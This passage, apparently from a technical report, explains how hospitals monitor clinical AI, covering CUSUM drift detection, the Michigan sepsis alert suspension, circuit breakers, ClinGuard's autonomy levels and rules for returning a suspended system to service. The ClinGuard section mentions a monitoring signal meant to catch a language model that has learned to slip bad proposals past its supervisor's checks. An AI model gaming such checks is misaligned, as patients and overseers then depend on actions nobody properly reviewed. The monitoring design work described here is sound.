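The CUSUM changes only when a case is reviewed, so a quiet weekend does not affect it. Other detectors give errors less weight as time passes, so the right alarm limit depends on how many cases a hospital reviews. Suppose a score rises by one for every error and halves every week. In a hospital that reviews 50 cases a week, the score would average about 3.6 when the alert is healthy and 10.8 when it is degraded, so a limit of 8 would be reasonable. With the same limit, a hospital that reviews ten cases a week might never get a warning, because its score would average only 2.2 with a degraded alert. In a hospital that reviews 200, the score would average 14.4 even with a healthy alert, and the alarm would sound almost constantly.

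*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) shows how the time between actions can change a detector's alarms, using recordings of 20 runs by software agents that repair code. A score that halved every 150 seconds gave a nearly constant alarm when no time passed between actions, and no alarm when a minute or more passed. A CUSUM on the same errors raised identical alarms at all nine intervals tested. The experiment did not involve patients, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector whose score decays with elapsed time.

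Counting by cases cannot detect a crash that stops the system from producing recommendations, because no new cases arrive and the sum does not change. The delay in days also depends on the review rate. A delay of 36 cases lasts just over a day at 200 reviews a week and almost four weeks at ten. A hospital therefore needs a case-based check for accuracy and a time-based check for whether output has stopped.

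### Outcomes that arrive late

All these delays start when the hospital learns whether a recommendation was right. If reviewers have to wait 30 days for a final diagnosis, the sepsis alert could be degraded for about five weeks before the CUSUM reaches its limit. At 50 cases a week, the CUSUM accounts for only five days of that, so getting the diagnoses sooner would help much more than a better statistical method.

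Outcomes that arrive early can also mislead. Patients who go home after two days may have a final diagnosis weeks before those who spend a month in intensive care. If the hospital analyses all the diagnoses it has so far, recent weeks will contain too many easy cases and the model will seem to have improved. The hospital should compare groups of patients after the same length of follow-up, even though this means leaving out some of the newest results.

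Monitoring can rely on a substitute that is available before the final outcome. Andersen and colleagues cite a proposal to use deaths within five days to monitor a model that predicts death within 30 days. This would catch a fault that affects the sickest patients but could miss one that affects people who die in the third week. Reviewers can also judge a sample of charts within days, as in the invented sepsis alert. This is faster than waiting for a discharge diagnosis, but it takes staff time and the reviewers may disagree.

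### When treatment prevents the predicted event

An alert that leads to effective treatment can make an accurate model look inaccurate. Suppose that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of septic shock without extra treatment, and the model estimates this correctly. The alert prompts clinicians to treat all 100, and treatment prevents half of the cases. Twenty patients develop shock, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If clinicians come to trust the alert and treat patients sooner, the apparent error grows.

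*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a hospital can avoid the problem by monitoring only the patients who did not get the extra treatment. The overall error rate or AUROC for these patients would be a poor guide, because most of them have low predicted risks and the mix of patients changes with clinicians' trust in the model. The hospital should instead compare outcomes over time among untreated patients with the same predicted risk.

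Feng and colleagues prove that this comparison is valid if either of two conditions holds. One is that clinicians decide whether to treat using only recorded information that the comparison takes into account, such as the model's score. This condition often fails because clinicians also act on signs that are never recorded, such as a patient's grey skin.

The other condition allows clinicians to consider more than the predicted risk when choosing whom to treat, provided that the resulting bias stays constant. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 40%, clinicians may treat those who look sickest, leaving an untreated group in which only 30% develop shock. If that ten-point gap stays constant, a later rise in the untreated rate to 45% means that the true risk at that score has risen by 15 points, and the hospital should investigate.

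A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart built for these comparisons has a limit that changes as patients arrive, because the mix of untreated patients changes too. To set the limit, the software simulates many sequences of outcomes in which the model's performance has not changed, and finds how high the sum rises by chance. In simulations with a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the actual rate was above 10% when there was little data from before monitoring began, but it approached 10% as more of this data was added.

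The method works poorly where clinicians treat almost everyone at high risk. Feng and colleagues simulated clinicians who treated nearly all patients with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the change mainly affected high-risk patients, detection took much longer because hardly any of them remained untreated. This problem is likely in sepsis, where doctors give antibiotics to nearly all patients with high scores. In another simulation, clinicians began relying more on information outside the record just as the model deteriorated, and the chance of detecting the fault fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this coincidence unlikely.

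Alternatively, the hospital could weight the untreated patients to represent everyone, but it would need to know how likely each patient was to be treated. That probability shifts as clinicians gain or lose trust in the model, and untreated patients who had been almost certain to receive treatment would get enormous weights. Feng and colleagues also mention withholding the model's recommendations for randomly chosen patients where this is ethical. This would be difficult to justify for sepsis unless the hospital doubted that the alert helped at all. Even then, clinicians would treat many of those patients on their own judgement, so withholding recommendations would reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

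Chart review avoids part of the problem because reviewers can ask whether the information available at the time justified an assessment, rather than whether the patient went into shock. But knowing that the patient recovered may still influence them.

Retraining a model while monitoring it also delays the alarm. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, continual retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients after a large change. After a small change, the alarm went off less than half the time, often because retraining had already corrected the model, so a missing alarm can mean that retraining is working. On past surgical records, their CUSUM raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a fixed model that predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

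### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

Few hospitals monitor their models this systematically. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after launch. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a 2025 interview study, found that most institutions used ad hoc methods. Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, says that US and European regulators stress monitoring but do not specify how to detect declining performance.

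The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota is one of the better-documented exceptions. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the clinic monitors Control Tower, a model that identifies hospital patients who may need palliative care. The model uses 126 variables and runs about 80,000 times a day. Four members of the data science team take monthly turns checking it every Monday and Thursday, which takes five to ten minutes when nothing is wrong.

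One team using a model to predict the need for palliative care had no confirmed outcomes to compare with the predictions. Its monitoring screens show how the risk scores, the model's 126 variables and the amount of missing data have changed since training. They also show how many predictions the model made each day, and a drop to zero would point to a broken data feed. The team had planned to check whether the relation between the data and the need for palliative care was changing, but left this out because the platform was not ready when a clinical trial of the model began.

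Most of the faults it reports were technical. A sample of 14 log entries from August 2019 to May 2023 includes an unannounced server restart, an expired security certificate and errors after an upgrade of the record system. The exception was a gradual fall in the number of troponin tests, which measure damage to the heart. The laboratory had adopted a new code for the test, absent from the training data, so the model was no longer receiving all the results. Much the same fault disabled the amiodarone reminder in Boston. In this case, the team noticed the fall on a chart of the input data, linked the new code to the old variable, and did not need to retrain the model.

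The sample comes from emails and is not a full count, so it doesn't establish the detection rate or how many warnings were false. The platform marks a variable in red if a statistical test finds a change at the 5% level. With 126 variables, about six would turn red by chance even if nothing had changed. Faust and colleagues found that team members could disagree about whether a 5% shift mattered, and they settled such questions by email.

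### Detecting shifts without outcomes in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a more automatic approach on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a model to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Their detector passes recent patients' data through a model and compares the pattern of its outputs with the pattern for earlier patients. If the patterns differ by more than chance would explain, the detector reports a shift without waiting for deaths to be recorded.

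The detector found shifts between academic and community hospitals, among younger patients and those from nursing homes, and after one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. Some of these shifts were harmful. AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the change in testing for BNP, a marker of heart failure. But the detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, whereas at Mayo a new code for troponin was enough to cause a problem. It is therefore hard to tell from the name of a test whether changing it will matter.

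The COVID-19 results show why window length matters. The researchers detected no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but a rolling 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. They chose 14 days because the average hospital stay was just under two weeks.

Subasri and colleagues then used the detector to decide when to retrain the model. They report that this raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. That gain is hard to believe, because the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, and they report 0.75 to 0.87 for the disease groups they list. They call the evaluation prospective, but they simulated it on past records and seem to have chosen the retraining settings using the same 18 months on which they measured the gain. The detector could also miss a fault like the lactate example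 if the model's outputs kept their usual pattern while becoming less accurate.

Most other evidence also comes from outside routine care. Andersen and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2023 and found 39 sources that described specific ways to monitor clinical AI. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported a method that had been tested or used in a clinical setting. The most common measures, such as sensitivity and AUROC, require confirmed outcomes, and the sources rarely gave reasons for choosing them. Three discussed monitoring for fairness between patient groups, and one of these reported doing it in practice. The only official guideline the reviewers found seemed to rely on hospitals having the outcomes they needed. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 simulation study of monitoring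 across several hospitals, still identifies only a small number of recent reports of monitoring systems in operation.

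## Circuit breakers: suspending the system after repeated failures

In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital had its Epic sepsis alerts switched off after nurses complained that there were too many. A circuit breaker replaces this kind of judgement with a rule that suspends the system when it reaches a limit set in advance.

### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

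Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give the first-hand account in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They report that the hospital's clinical AI governing committee took the model out of use because of spurious alerts. One of them chairs the committee, presumably Karandeep Singh, the only one from Michigan. They attribute the alerts to dataset shift, another term for drift. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, because many patients now had a fever from a virus.

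*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) dates the pause to between three and four weeks after Michigan's first COVID-19 hospitalisation. The researchers counted the alerts the model would generate at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, with a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
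|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

The study did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have pointed to people in real danger. Calling the alerts "spurious" was therefore a judgement by the clinicians and the committee. The suspension still seems reasonable. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infection, so even an accurate alert might have prompted the wrong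 response to COVID-19. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* also reports Singh as saying that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts.

An automatic rule might not have acted much sooner than Michigan did. In the combined data, the share of patients with an alert first passed 13.5%, one and a half times the usual share, two weeks after the first case. A rule that required two weeks in a row above that limit would have tripped at the end of the following week, about when Michigan acted. Michigan's own share may have risen earlier or later than the average of 24 hospitals.

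In their letter, Finlayson and colleagues list 14 causes of dataset shift and recommend retraining or adjusting the model for most of them. They mention temporarily deactivating the model for only one cause, which covers new diseases and other unexpected events. But retraining takes time, and the hospital still has to decide whether clinicians should see the model's output while engineers work on it.

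### The three states of a software breaker

The idea of an automatic breaker comes from software engineering. Bholani (2026), in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, credits the pattern to Nygard, who described it in 2007. For example, a hospital's record system might send every prescription to an outside service that checks for drug interactions. If the service stops responding, each request could wait 30 seconds before giving up, and doctors' screens would freeze. A breaker between the two systems has three states, named after an electrical circuit, which carries current only when closed:

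- Closed: requests go through as normal, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: after perhaps five failures in a row, the breaker blocks all requests, and the record system immediately shows that interaction checking is unavailable.
- Half-open: after a waiting period, the breaker lets one request through as a test. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

The waiting period prevents the service from switching on and off every few seconds. Bholani also recommends restoring traffic gradually, so that a newly recovered service does not receive a flood of requests. He proposes the breaker for software agents that choose between tools such as payment services, but his experiments did not test it.

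His system counts timeouts, error messages and refused connections as failures, and software can detect all of these immediately. It would not detect a wrong clinical recommendation this way, because the recommendation arrives on time and in the right format. The faulty drug-class service in Boston was still answering requests, so a software breaker would have stayed closed throughout. Confidence scores do not solve this problem. A technology developer interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) warned that handing cases to a human when confidence is low fails if the model is "highly confident *and* wrong".

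The half-open state also has to change. One successful request is good evidence that a crashed service is working again, but one correct sepsis recommendation is almost no evidence that the alert has recovered, because even the degraded alert is right 85% of the time. Testing suspect advice on patients would also put them at risk. A clinical breaker should therefore run its trial in shadow mode over many cases.

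### Deciding what counts as a failure

The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* gives the example of a medical system that stops recommending diagnoses if its confidence falls below 85%, its error rate exceeds 2% or it responds too slowly. These limits are only illustrations and would not suit the sepsis alert. The alert has a 5% error rate even when it works normally, so a 2% limit would keep it suspended almost permanently. The confidence limit might never trip after the change of lactate test, because the model's confidence would stay high. A hospital has to base its limits on how its own system performs when working normally.

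For the sepsis alert, a failure should be a recommendation that reviewers judge to be wrong, whether the alert missed a case or asked for a needless assessment. An abstention should not count as a failure, because the system is supposed to withhold doubtful advice. However, a system that abstained for every patient would then never trip the circuit breaker, so the hospital needs a separate limit on the share of recommendations withheld. A clinician's override is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a failure, because the clinician may be wrong. If reviewers are too busy to check any cases one week, the hospital should not record that week as a pass. It could tolerate one such week and suspend the alert after two.

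Errors also differ in severity. Suppose a needless assessment scores one point and a missed sepsis case scores three, and a third of the errors are missed cases when the alert is working properly. The alert could then fail a weekly review at nine points instead of five errors. The table compares the two rules when 50 recommendations are reviewed each week.

| Condition of the alert | Weeks that fail with five or more errors | Weeks that fail with nine or more points |
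|---|---|---|
| Healthy, 5% errors | 10% | 9% |
| 10% errors, all the extra ones missed cases | 57% | 71% |
| 10% errors, all the extra ones needless assessments | 57% | 27% |

The weights make the breaker better at detecting missed cases and worse at detecting needless assessments, with about the same number of false alarms. This is a good tradeoff for sepsis, but a hospital whose nurses already ignore most alerts might want a separate limit on needless assessments.

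Some events are grave enough to suspend the system at once, such as attaching one patient's recommendation to another patient's record. A system that is working normally must almost never cause them. If the alert makes 1,000 recommendations a week and misses sepsis in 1.7% of them when working normally, a rule that tripped on any missed case would trip within days. An event that normally occurs once in 100,000 recommendations would cause a false trip about every 100 weeks. A death from sepsis is not enough by itself to suspend the alert, because patients also die after correct advice. Someone has to check quickly whether the recommendation was wrong, and the hospital could restrict the alert during that check.

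### How many failures before the system trips

In the invented example, the probability of a failed week is 0.104 for a healthy alert and 0.888 for a degraded one. A breaker that trips after a single failed week would suspend a healthy alert about every ten weeks. The obvious remedy is to wait for two failed weeks in a row.

If p is the chance that a week fails, the average wait for the first failed week is 1/p. One more week follows. With probability p it also fails and the breaker trips, and otherwise the wait starts again. The average time to a trip, T, is therefore

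T = 1/p + 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = (1 + p)/p².

This comes to about 103 weeks for a healthy alert and 2.4 weeks for a degraded one. Other rules give a different balance. The last column assumes each false suspension lasts four weeks.

| Rule for suspending the alert | Weeks between false trips | Weeks to detect a 15% error rate | Share of time a healthy alert is out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
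| One failed week | 10 | 1.1 | 29% |
| Two failed weeks out of any three | 59 | 2.3 | 6% |
| Two failed weeks in a row, or eight errors in one week | 81 | 1.7 | 5% |
| Two failed weeks in a row | 103 | 2.4 | 4% |
| Three failed weeks in a row | 1,000 | 3.8 | 0.4% |

Adding an immediate trip at eight errors works well because a healthy alert makes that many errors in only 0.3% of weeks, compared with 48% for a degraded one. That rule is better than "two out of any three" on every measure in the table. A CUSUM with a limit of 5 trips even faster, in about 1.3 weeks, and gives a false alarm about every 87 weeks.

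Whether to suspend an alert after two or three failed weeks depends on how much harm late and needless suspensions do. At 1,000 recommendations a week, a degraded alert gives about 100 more wrong recommendations each week than a healthy one. Waiting for a third failed week therefore adds about 140 wrong recommendations each time the alert degrades, and avoids a needless four-week suspension about once every two years. If the alert also degrades about once every two years, the hospital has to decide whether the 140 wrong recommendations would do more harm than the needless suspension.

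These figures are optimistic because they assume that a fault begins at the start of a week, that reviewers finish by the end of that week, that errors are independent, and that the error rate rises by a large amount. If it rose only to 8%, the two-week rule would take about ten weeks to trip. According to the Alan Turing Institute, the main weaknesses of circuit breakers include missing a gradual decline that stays within the limits and raising false alarms that may do more harm than the faults the breakers are meant to stop.

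False trips also add up across systems. A hospital with 20 alerts, each with its own two-week rule, would have a false trip about once every five weeks. If staff learned that most suspensions were mistakes, they might start overriding the breaker.

A limit set as a count, such as five errors, works only if the number of reviewed cases stays fixed. Five errors in 50 cases is a 10% error rate, but five in 20 is 25%. A limit set as a rate adjusts for this, but it is erratic in small samples, since one error in five cases gives 20%. The hospital could use a rate and require a minimum number of reviews before applying it.

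The hospital must also decide how much of the system to suspend. Suppose the 50 weekly reviews come from five wards, ten from each, and the alert degrades on only one ward, perhaps because that ward's monitors send faulty readings. The error rate for the whole hospital rises only from 5% to 7%, so the two-week rule takes about 17 weeks to trip, and it then also removes the alert from the four wards where it works. If each ward has its own breaker, and two errors in ten cases count as a failed week, the faulty ward's breaker trips in about seven weeks, but there is also a false trip on one of the five wards about every 29 weeks.

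A change that affects everyone, such as a new lactate test, calls for the hospital-wide breaker because that breaker combines all 50 reviews. A hospital could therefore run both, and it could also limit a suspension to one task. For example, a language-model assistant that gives wrong drug doses after an update might still be safe for finding old test results if the two functions do not share the fault.

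### While the alert is out of service

A sepsis alert appears only for high-risk patients, so when the alert is suspended, clinicians could take its absence to mean that a patient is not at high risk. Clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues may have made a similar mistake by reading a withheld score as a "no". The notice on every patient's chart might read: "The sepsis alert has been out of service on all wards since 14:00 on Tuesday. It is not checking this patient. Use the sepsis checklist each time you record vital signs."

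The checklist in that message is the fallback. During a suspension, a hospital could go back to the kind of simple rule used before risk models, based on temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white cell count. Such a rule would be a sensible substitute after a change of lactate test, because it does not use lactate, but it would have been a poor one at Michigan in April 2020, when fever had become a misleading sign of bacterial sepsis. The hospital needs to check that the fallback does not depend on whatever went wrong, so it should prepare more than one.

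### ClinGuard's levels of autonomy

A newer design from Duke University can restrict a system without shutting it down. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes software that supervises a language model as it handles care coordination, such as arranging a patient's move from hospital to a nursing facility. The language model proposes each step, and the software applies fixed rules to approve it, send it back for revision, block it or refer it to a person. The software gives no clinical advice, and no hospital has used it in live care. Three of the paper's five authors are inventors on a pending patent for the software.

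The supervised software works at one of three levels:

| Level | What the software may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Draft actions in shadow mode without carrying them out |
| 1 | Carry out actions that a person has approved |
| 2 | Carry out certain low-risk administrative actions by itself |

A hospital grants a level separately for each type of task, version of the procedure and hospital unit. In the nursing-facility example, sending the referral documents can reach Level 2, but a person must confirm the choice of facility. When the breaker trips, it lowers the level and sends the remaining work to staff. A separate kill switch stops a whole procedure.

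ClinGuard's breaker uses two sets of signals. Signals from individual transactions include a failed delivery, an overdue reply and a cluster of blocked proposals. ClinGuard evaluates these on arrival and aims to lower the level within seconds. Signals from many transactions include drift in the input data, differences between patient groups and signs that staff are getting too many alerts. ClinGuard evaluates these over a rolling window, seven days by default, and uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) to avoid reacting to isolated cases. Either set can lower the level automatically, but only a signal from an individual transaction can stop an action already under way.

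One of the slower signals is how much the supervisor's verdicts vary. Wu and colleagues measure this as entropy, which is zero when every verdict is the same and highest when all four verdicts are equally common. The signal is meant to detect a language model that has learned to get bad proposals past the checks. Because a model that works well also gets most of its proposals approved, the alarm compares the entropy with its normal level in shadow mode.

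It also goes off if ClinGuard approves every proposal when the rules have not changed recently. This condition seems too sensitive for a small unit. If 98% of proposals deserve approval and a unit handles 30 a week, all 30 will pass in about 55% of weeks.

In bench tests on one workstation, the kill switch took 0.131 milliseconds to act, and the breaker for blocked proposals took 0.472 milliseconds once its limit had been reached. This speed is useful for stopping an action under way, but it does little to shorten the time a fault affects patients, because the two-week rule takes 2.4 weeks to detect that the sepsis alert has degraded.

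The tests could not show whether the breaker trips at the right time. ClinGuard processed 674 proposals in the main load test and approved none, partly because the research records lacked screening forms, insurance details and contact information that its rules require. A breaker that counts blocked proposals could trip because a hospital's records are incomplete, even if the language model is working well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the downgrade triggers have not operated under live conditions. They plan a trial at Duke in which hospital units will switch to ClinGuard in random order. The trial will start at Level 0 and move to Level 1, with limits for downgrading and shutdown set beforehand.

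Clinical advice is harder to divide into levels. A hospital could respond to early failures by showing only the recommendations with the highest confidence scores, but this would not help after the lactate change, because the wrong recommendations have high confidence scores. A safer intermediate step might be to show the alert only after the clinician has recorded a judgement, although this could cause a dangerous delay in an emergency.

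### Other recent designs

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar layer of control for software that gives advice about osteoporosis. It divides the software into nine "skills", such as estimating fracture risk or suggesting treatment, and registers what each may do and what should happen when it fails. Repeated overrides, drift, bias against a group of patients or a safety event can trigger a warning, a restriction, suspension or a new round of validation. If one skill were suspended, the others would stay in service, though any that use its output would need another source. The design is a specification without numerical limits, so nobody can calculate how often failures would trigger these responses.

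Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, place a separate safety evaluator between an AI system and its users. The surrounding software blocks unsafe actions, and withholds or refers actions when the evaluator is uncertain or too few similar cases have been audited. If an update to the evaluator causes problems, the operators can return to the previous version. Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated the design in a simulated clinical setting, not in live care.

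When an update causes the fault, returning to an earlier version is often better than suspending the system, because patients keep a working system. This would probably have undone the faulty software upgrade in Boston, but it would not have helped in Michigan, where the problem came from a change in the patients rather than a change to the model.

### The harm of suspending a system

A hospital deciding whether to suspend a degraded system should compare it with care without the system, not with the system at its best. Suppose that a sepsis alert's error rate has tripled, and that of the 70 patients a week who develop sepsis, clinicians using the alert recognise 45 in time. If staff have kept in practice and would recognise 50 without the alert, suspending it helps five patients a week. If staff have relied on the alert for years and would recognise only 40 without it, suspending it harms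 five patients a week.

Macrae's interviewees expected such dependence to develop. Between 2019 and 2021, he conducted 40 interviews with 35 regulators, developers, clinicians, managers and other experts working on AI in English healthcare. They worried that hospitals would redesign care around a tool. For example, software that reads a scan in seconds lets a clinic give patients a result during their visit that might otherwise take weeks. If the software suddenly became unavailable, the clinic could not easily substitute another product, and the delay would spread to every later step. Some also feared that hospitals would not keep enough trained staff to work without it. These were predictions by people with practical experience, and the study did not observe any suspensions.

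A false trip suspends a working alert, so some patients miss correct warnings. It also returns every case to staff, who may not have time for the extra assessments. Faults may also be most likely when staff have the least time for extra work, such as at the start of a pandemic.

A circuit breaker can itself cause an outage. ClinGuard authorises nothing if it can't confirm which version of the rules applies or write to its log. Wu and colleagues say this protects against unauthorised actions but means hospitals need a plan for when the supervisor is down. The choice is harder for a sepsis alert, because if the monitoring software crashes while the alert seems to be working, stopping the alert immediately could do more harm than running it unmonitored for an hour.

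Interviewees in Macrae's study were less worried where hospitals deliberately maintained people's ability to do the task. A hospital could do this by switching off the sepsis alert on one ward for a planned shift each month, with extra staff present and the checklist in use. It could also compare how quickly patients received antibiotics on those shifts and on ordinary ones to estimate how well its staff manage without the alert. The hospital needs that estimate to set the breaker's limit.

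## Returning to service after a run of clean windows

Once the breaker has suspended the sepsis alert, the hospital needs a rule for bringing it back. The alert keeps running in shadow mode, and reviewers check 50 of its hidden recommendations each week. A week counts as clean if they find four errors or fewer. If the hospital restored the alert after the first clean week, it would sometimes restore a degraded one, because a degraded alert has a clean week about one time in nine by chance.

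The size of that risk depends on how many suspensions were justified. A breaker that trips after two failed weeks in a row suspends a healthy alert about once every 103 weeks. If real faults also appear about once every two years, roughly half of all suspensions remove a healthy alert. A healthy alert passes a week with probability 0.896 and a degraded one with probability 0.112, so one passing week raises the odds that the alert is healthy from even to eight to one, which still leaves an 11% chance that it is degraded.

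### Three clean weeks in a row

A stricter rule restores the alert only after k clean windows in a row. A counter starts at zero, goes up by one after each clean window, and returns to zero after any failed window.

Let q be the chance that a window is clean, and assume that the windows are independent. The next k windows are then all clean with probability q^k. To find the average wait, W(k), note that the alert must first complete a run of k − 1 and then pass one more week. If it fails that week, it starts again. Therefore

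W(k) = W(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − q)W(k), which gives W(k) = (1 − q^k) / ((1 − q)q^k).

With k = 3, a healthy alert passes its first three weeks with probability 0.72 and returns after about 3.8 weeks on average. A degraded alert passes three weeks in a row with probability 0.0014 and takes about 800 weeks, or more than 15 years, to return on average. The table gives the average wait in weeks and adds a column for a partly repaired alert.

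| Clean weeks required | Healthy, 5% errors | Partly repaired, 10% errors | Degraded, 15% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 89 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 20 | 800 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 49 | 7,200 |

The rule is much less effective at keeping a partly repaired alert out of service. An alert that still has twice its normal error rate has an 8% chance of returning after the first three weeks, and on average it returns within five months.

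A single count over all three weeks does slightly better than separate weekly counts. If the hospital allows at most nine errors in 150 cases, a healthy alert passes 78% of the time, compared with 72% under weekly counts, and an alert with a 10% error rate passes 6% of the time, compared with 8%. Weekly counts are better at catching a fault that has just begun, because nine errors in the last week and none before it would meet the combined limit but fail the weekly one.

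A clean window also has to pass its data checks, and every extra check makes it harder for a healthy system to return. The Mayo Clinic's platform tests 126 variables at the 5% level. If those tests were independent, a healthy system would pass all 126 in only about one window in 640, so a hospital that required this would practically never return its system to service. The hospital should instead require a few checks that relate to the fault.

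If reviewers manage only 20 cases in a week and the limit stays at four errors, a degraded alert passes 83% of the time. The hospital should keep the window open until reviewers have finished all 50 cases. If they have to wait 30 days for final diagnoses, a healthy alert takes about eight weeks on average to return to service, instead of four.

### A fault that comes and goes

The figure of 800 weeks is for an alert that is degraded every week. Suppose instead that the laboratory uses a second analyser when the first is busy, and that the second gives lower lactate readings. The alert is then degraded only while the second analyser is in use. If the chance of a switch is one in five each week, healthy and degraded spells each last five weeks on average.

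If the breaker trips on this alert during a bad spell, the alert returns to service without any repair once it has collected three clean weeks, which takes about 12 weeks on average. It then stays in service for about 7.5 weeks, and is degraded for about 2.4 of them, before the breaker trips again. At 1,000 recommendations a week, each cycle adds about 240 wrong recommendations, and the cycle repeats every four or five months.

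Liu (2026), in *ADE-PRF*, describes the same pattern in groups of software agents built on language models. Operators restart services and clear stored data, and the system recovers, but it soon degrades again because the cause remains. Liu calls this a "fix-and-relapse" cycle and claims that each round brings the next failure sooner. The evidence for that claim is thin, since the preprint's 15 days of monitoring contained only two episodes of degradation.

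### Making return harder than staying in service

The simplest protection against an intermittent fault is to require a longer run of clean windows. With six clean weeks instead of three, the alternating alert stays out of service for about 36 weeks on average instead of 12. But a repaired alert takes nine weeks to return instead of about four, and the alternating alert still returns with its fault unrepaired.

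Hysteresis makes returning to service harder than staying in service, so that a system near the limit does not switch on and off repeatedly. Requiring two failed weeks to trip and three clean weeks to return is one form of it. *Load Testing for Machine Learning Model Serving Systems at Scale* (Abdelfattah, Tirumalai and colleagues, 2026) describes software at Meta that uses the same numbers. The software measures how servers that run AI models cope with heavy traffic, and grades them in five states from healthy to overloaded. It moves a server to a worse state after two consecutive windows and to a better one after three. Abdelfattah and colleagues chose these numbers by trial and found that longer runs added delay without making the result much more reliable. A hospital may need a longer run, because it has to judge each recommendation from a small sample, whereas Meta's software measures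 response times directly.

Another form of hysteresis is a stricter error limit for return. Suppose a week with five errors still counts as failed while the alert is in service, but a suspended alert needs three or fewer errors for a clean week. If return requires three such weeks, a healthy alert returns after about 5.3 weeks, the same as when four clean weeks are required under the ordinary limit. An alert with a 10% error rate takes about 84 weeks instead of 49. The stricter limit is the better choice here because it keeps a half-repaired alert out for longer without further delaying a healthy one.

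The hospital can also require a longer run after each repeat trip, for example going from three clean weeks to six and then twelve if the trips fall within a year. A run of twelve would keep the alternating alert out of service for about five years on average, but it would also keep a properly repaired alert out for about six months. That delay is hard to justify unless the earlier trips are good evidence of a recurring fault. They usually would be, since a healthy alert that trips by chance once every 103 weeks on average will rarely trip three times in a year.

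None of these rules would reveal the second analyser, but requiring a cause analysis might. Reviewers could then check 50 cases with readings from that analyser and know within a week whether the repair had worked, rather than waiting to see whether errors return. The hospital could also add a check on each analyser's average reading to its definition of a clean window.

The hospital should not always require a known cause before it returns an alert to service. If half of all suspensions are false, half of all investigations will find nothing, and a strict requirement would keep those working alerts off for good. A reasonable rule might set a deadline for the investigation. If no cause has been found by then, the alert would need a longer run of clean windows and a limited trial before it returned everywhere.

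### Grave errors and missed cases

Three clean weeks contain 150 reviewed cases, which is too few to rule out rare errors. If grave errors occur at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. This gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n cases without a grave error.

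For 150 error-free cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 2%. At 1,000 recommendations a week, that rate would mean 20 grave errors a week. To show that such errors occur less than once in 100,000 recommendations, the hospital would need 300,000 error-free cases, or almost six years of the alert's entire output.

Software can narrow the gap for errors it can detect. For example, it could check that every hidden recommendation belongs to the right patient's record. Three weeks without a mismatch would then cover 3,000 cases and lower the limit to 0.1%. For serious errors that only a clinician can recognise, the hospital has to rely on finding the cause and trying to reproduce the error.

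The weekly sample provides little information about missed sepsis, even though missed sepsis is not rare. If 7% of patients have sepsis, a sample of 150 cases includes about ten sepsis patients. On the earlier figures, a healthy alert misses about a quarter of sepsis patients, so two or three of the ten. An alert that missed half would still miss three or fewer of the ten about 17% of the time.

Reviewers can deal with this by checking a second sample drawn only from patients with confirmed sepsis, but they should keep its results separate. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026), which gives recommendations for laboratories that use AI to examine tissue samples, warns that a test set with extra disease cases can distort the share of alerts that prove correct. The second sample can show how much sepsis the alert misses, but not how many of its warnings on an ordinary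 ward would be false.

### Evidence while the system is off

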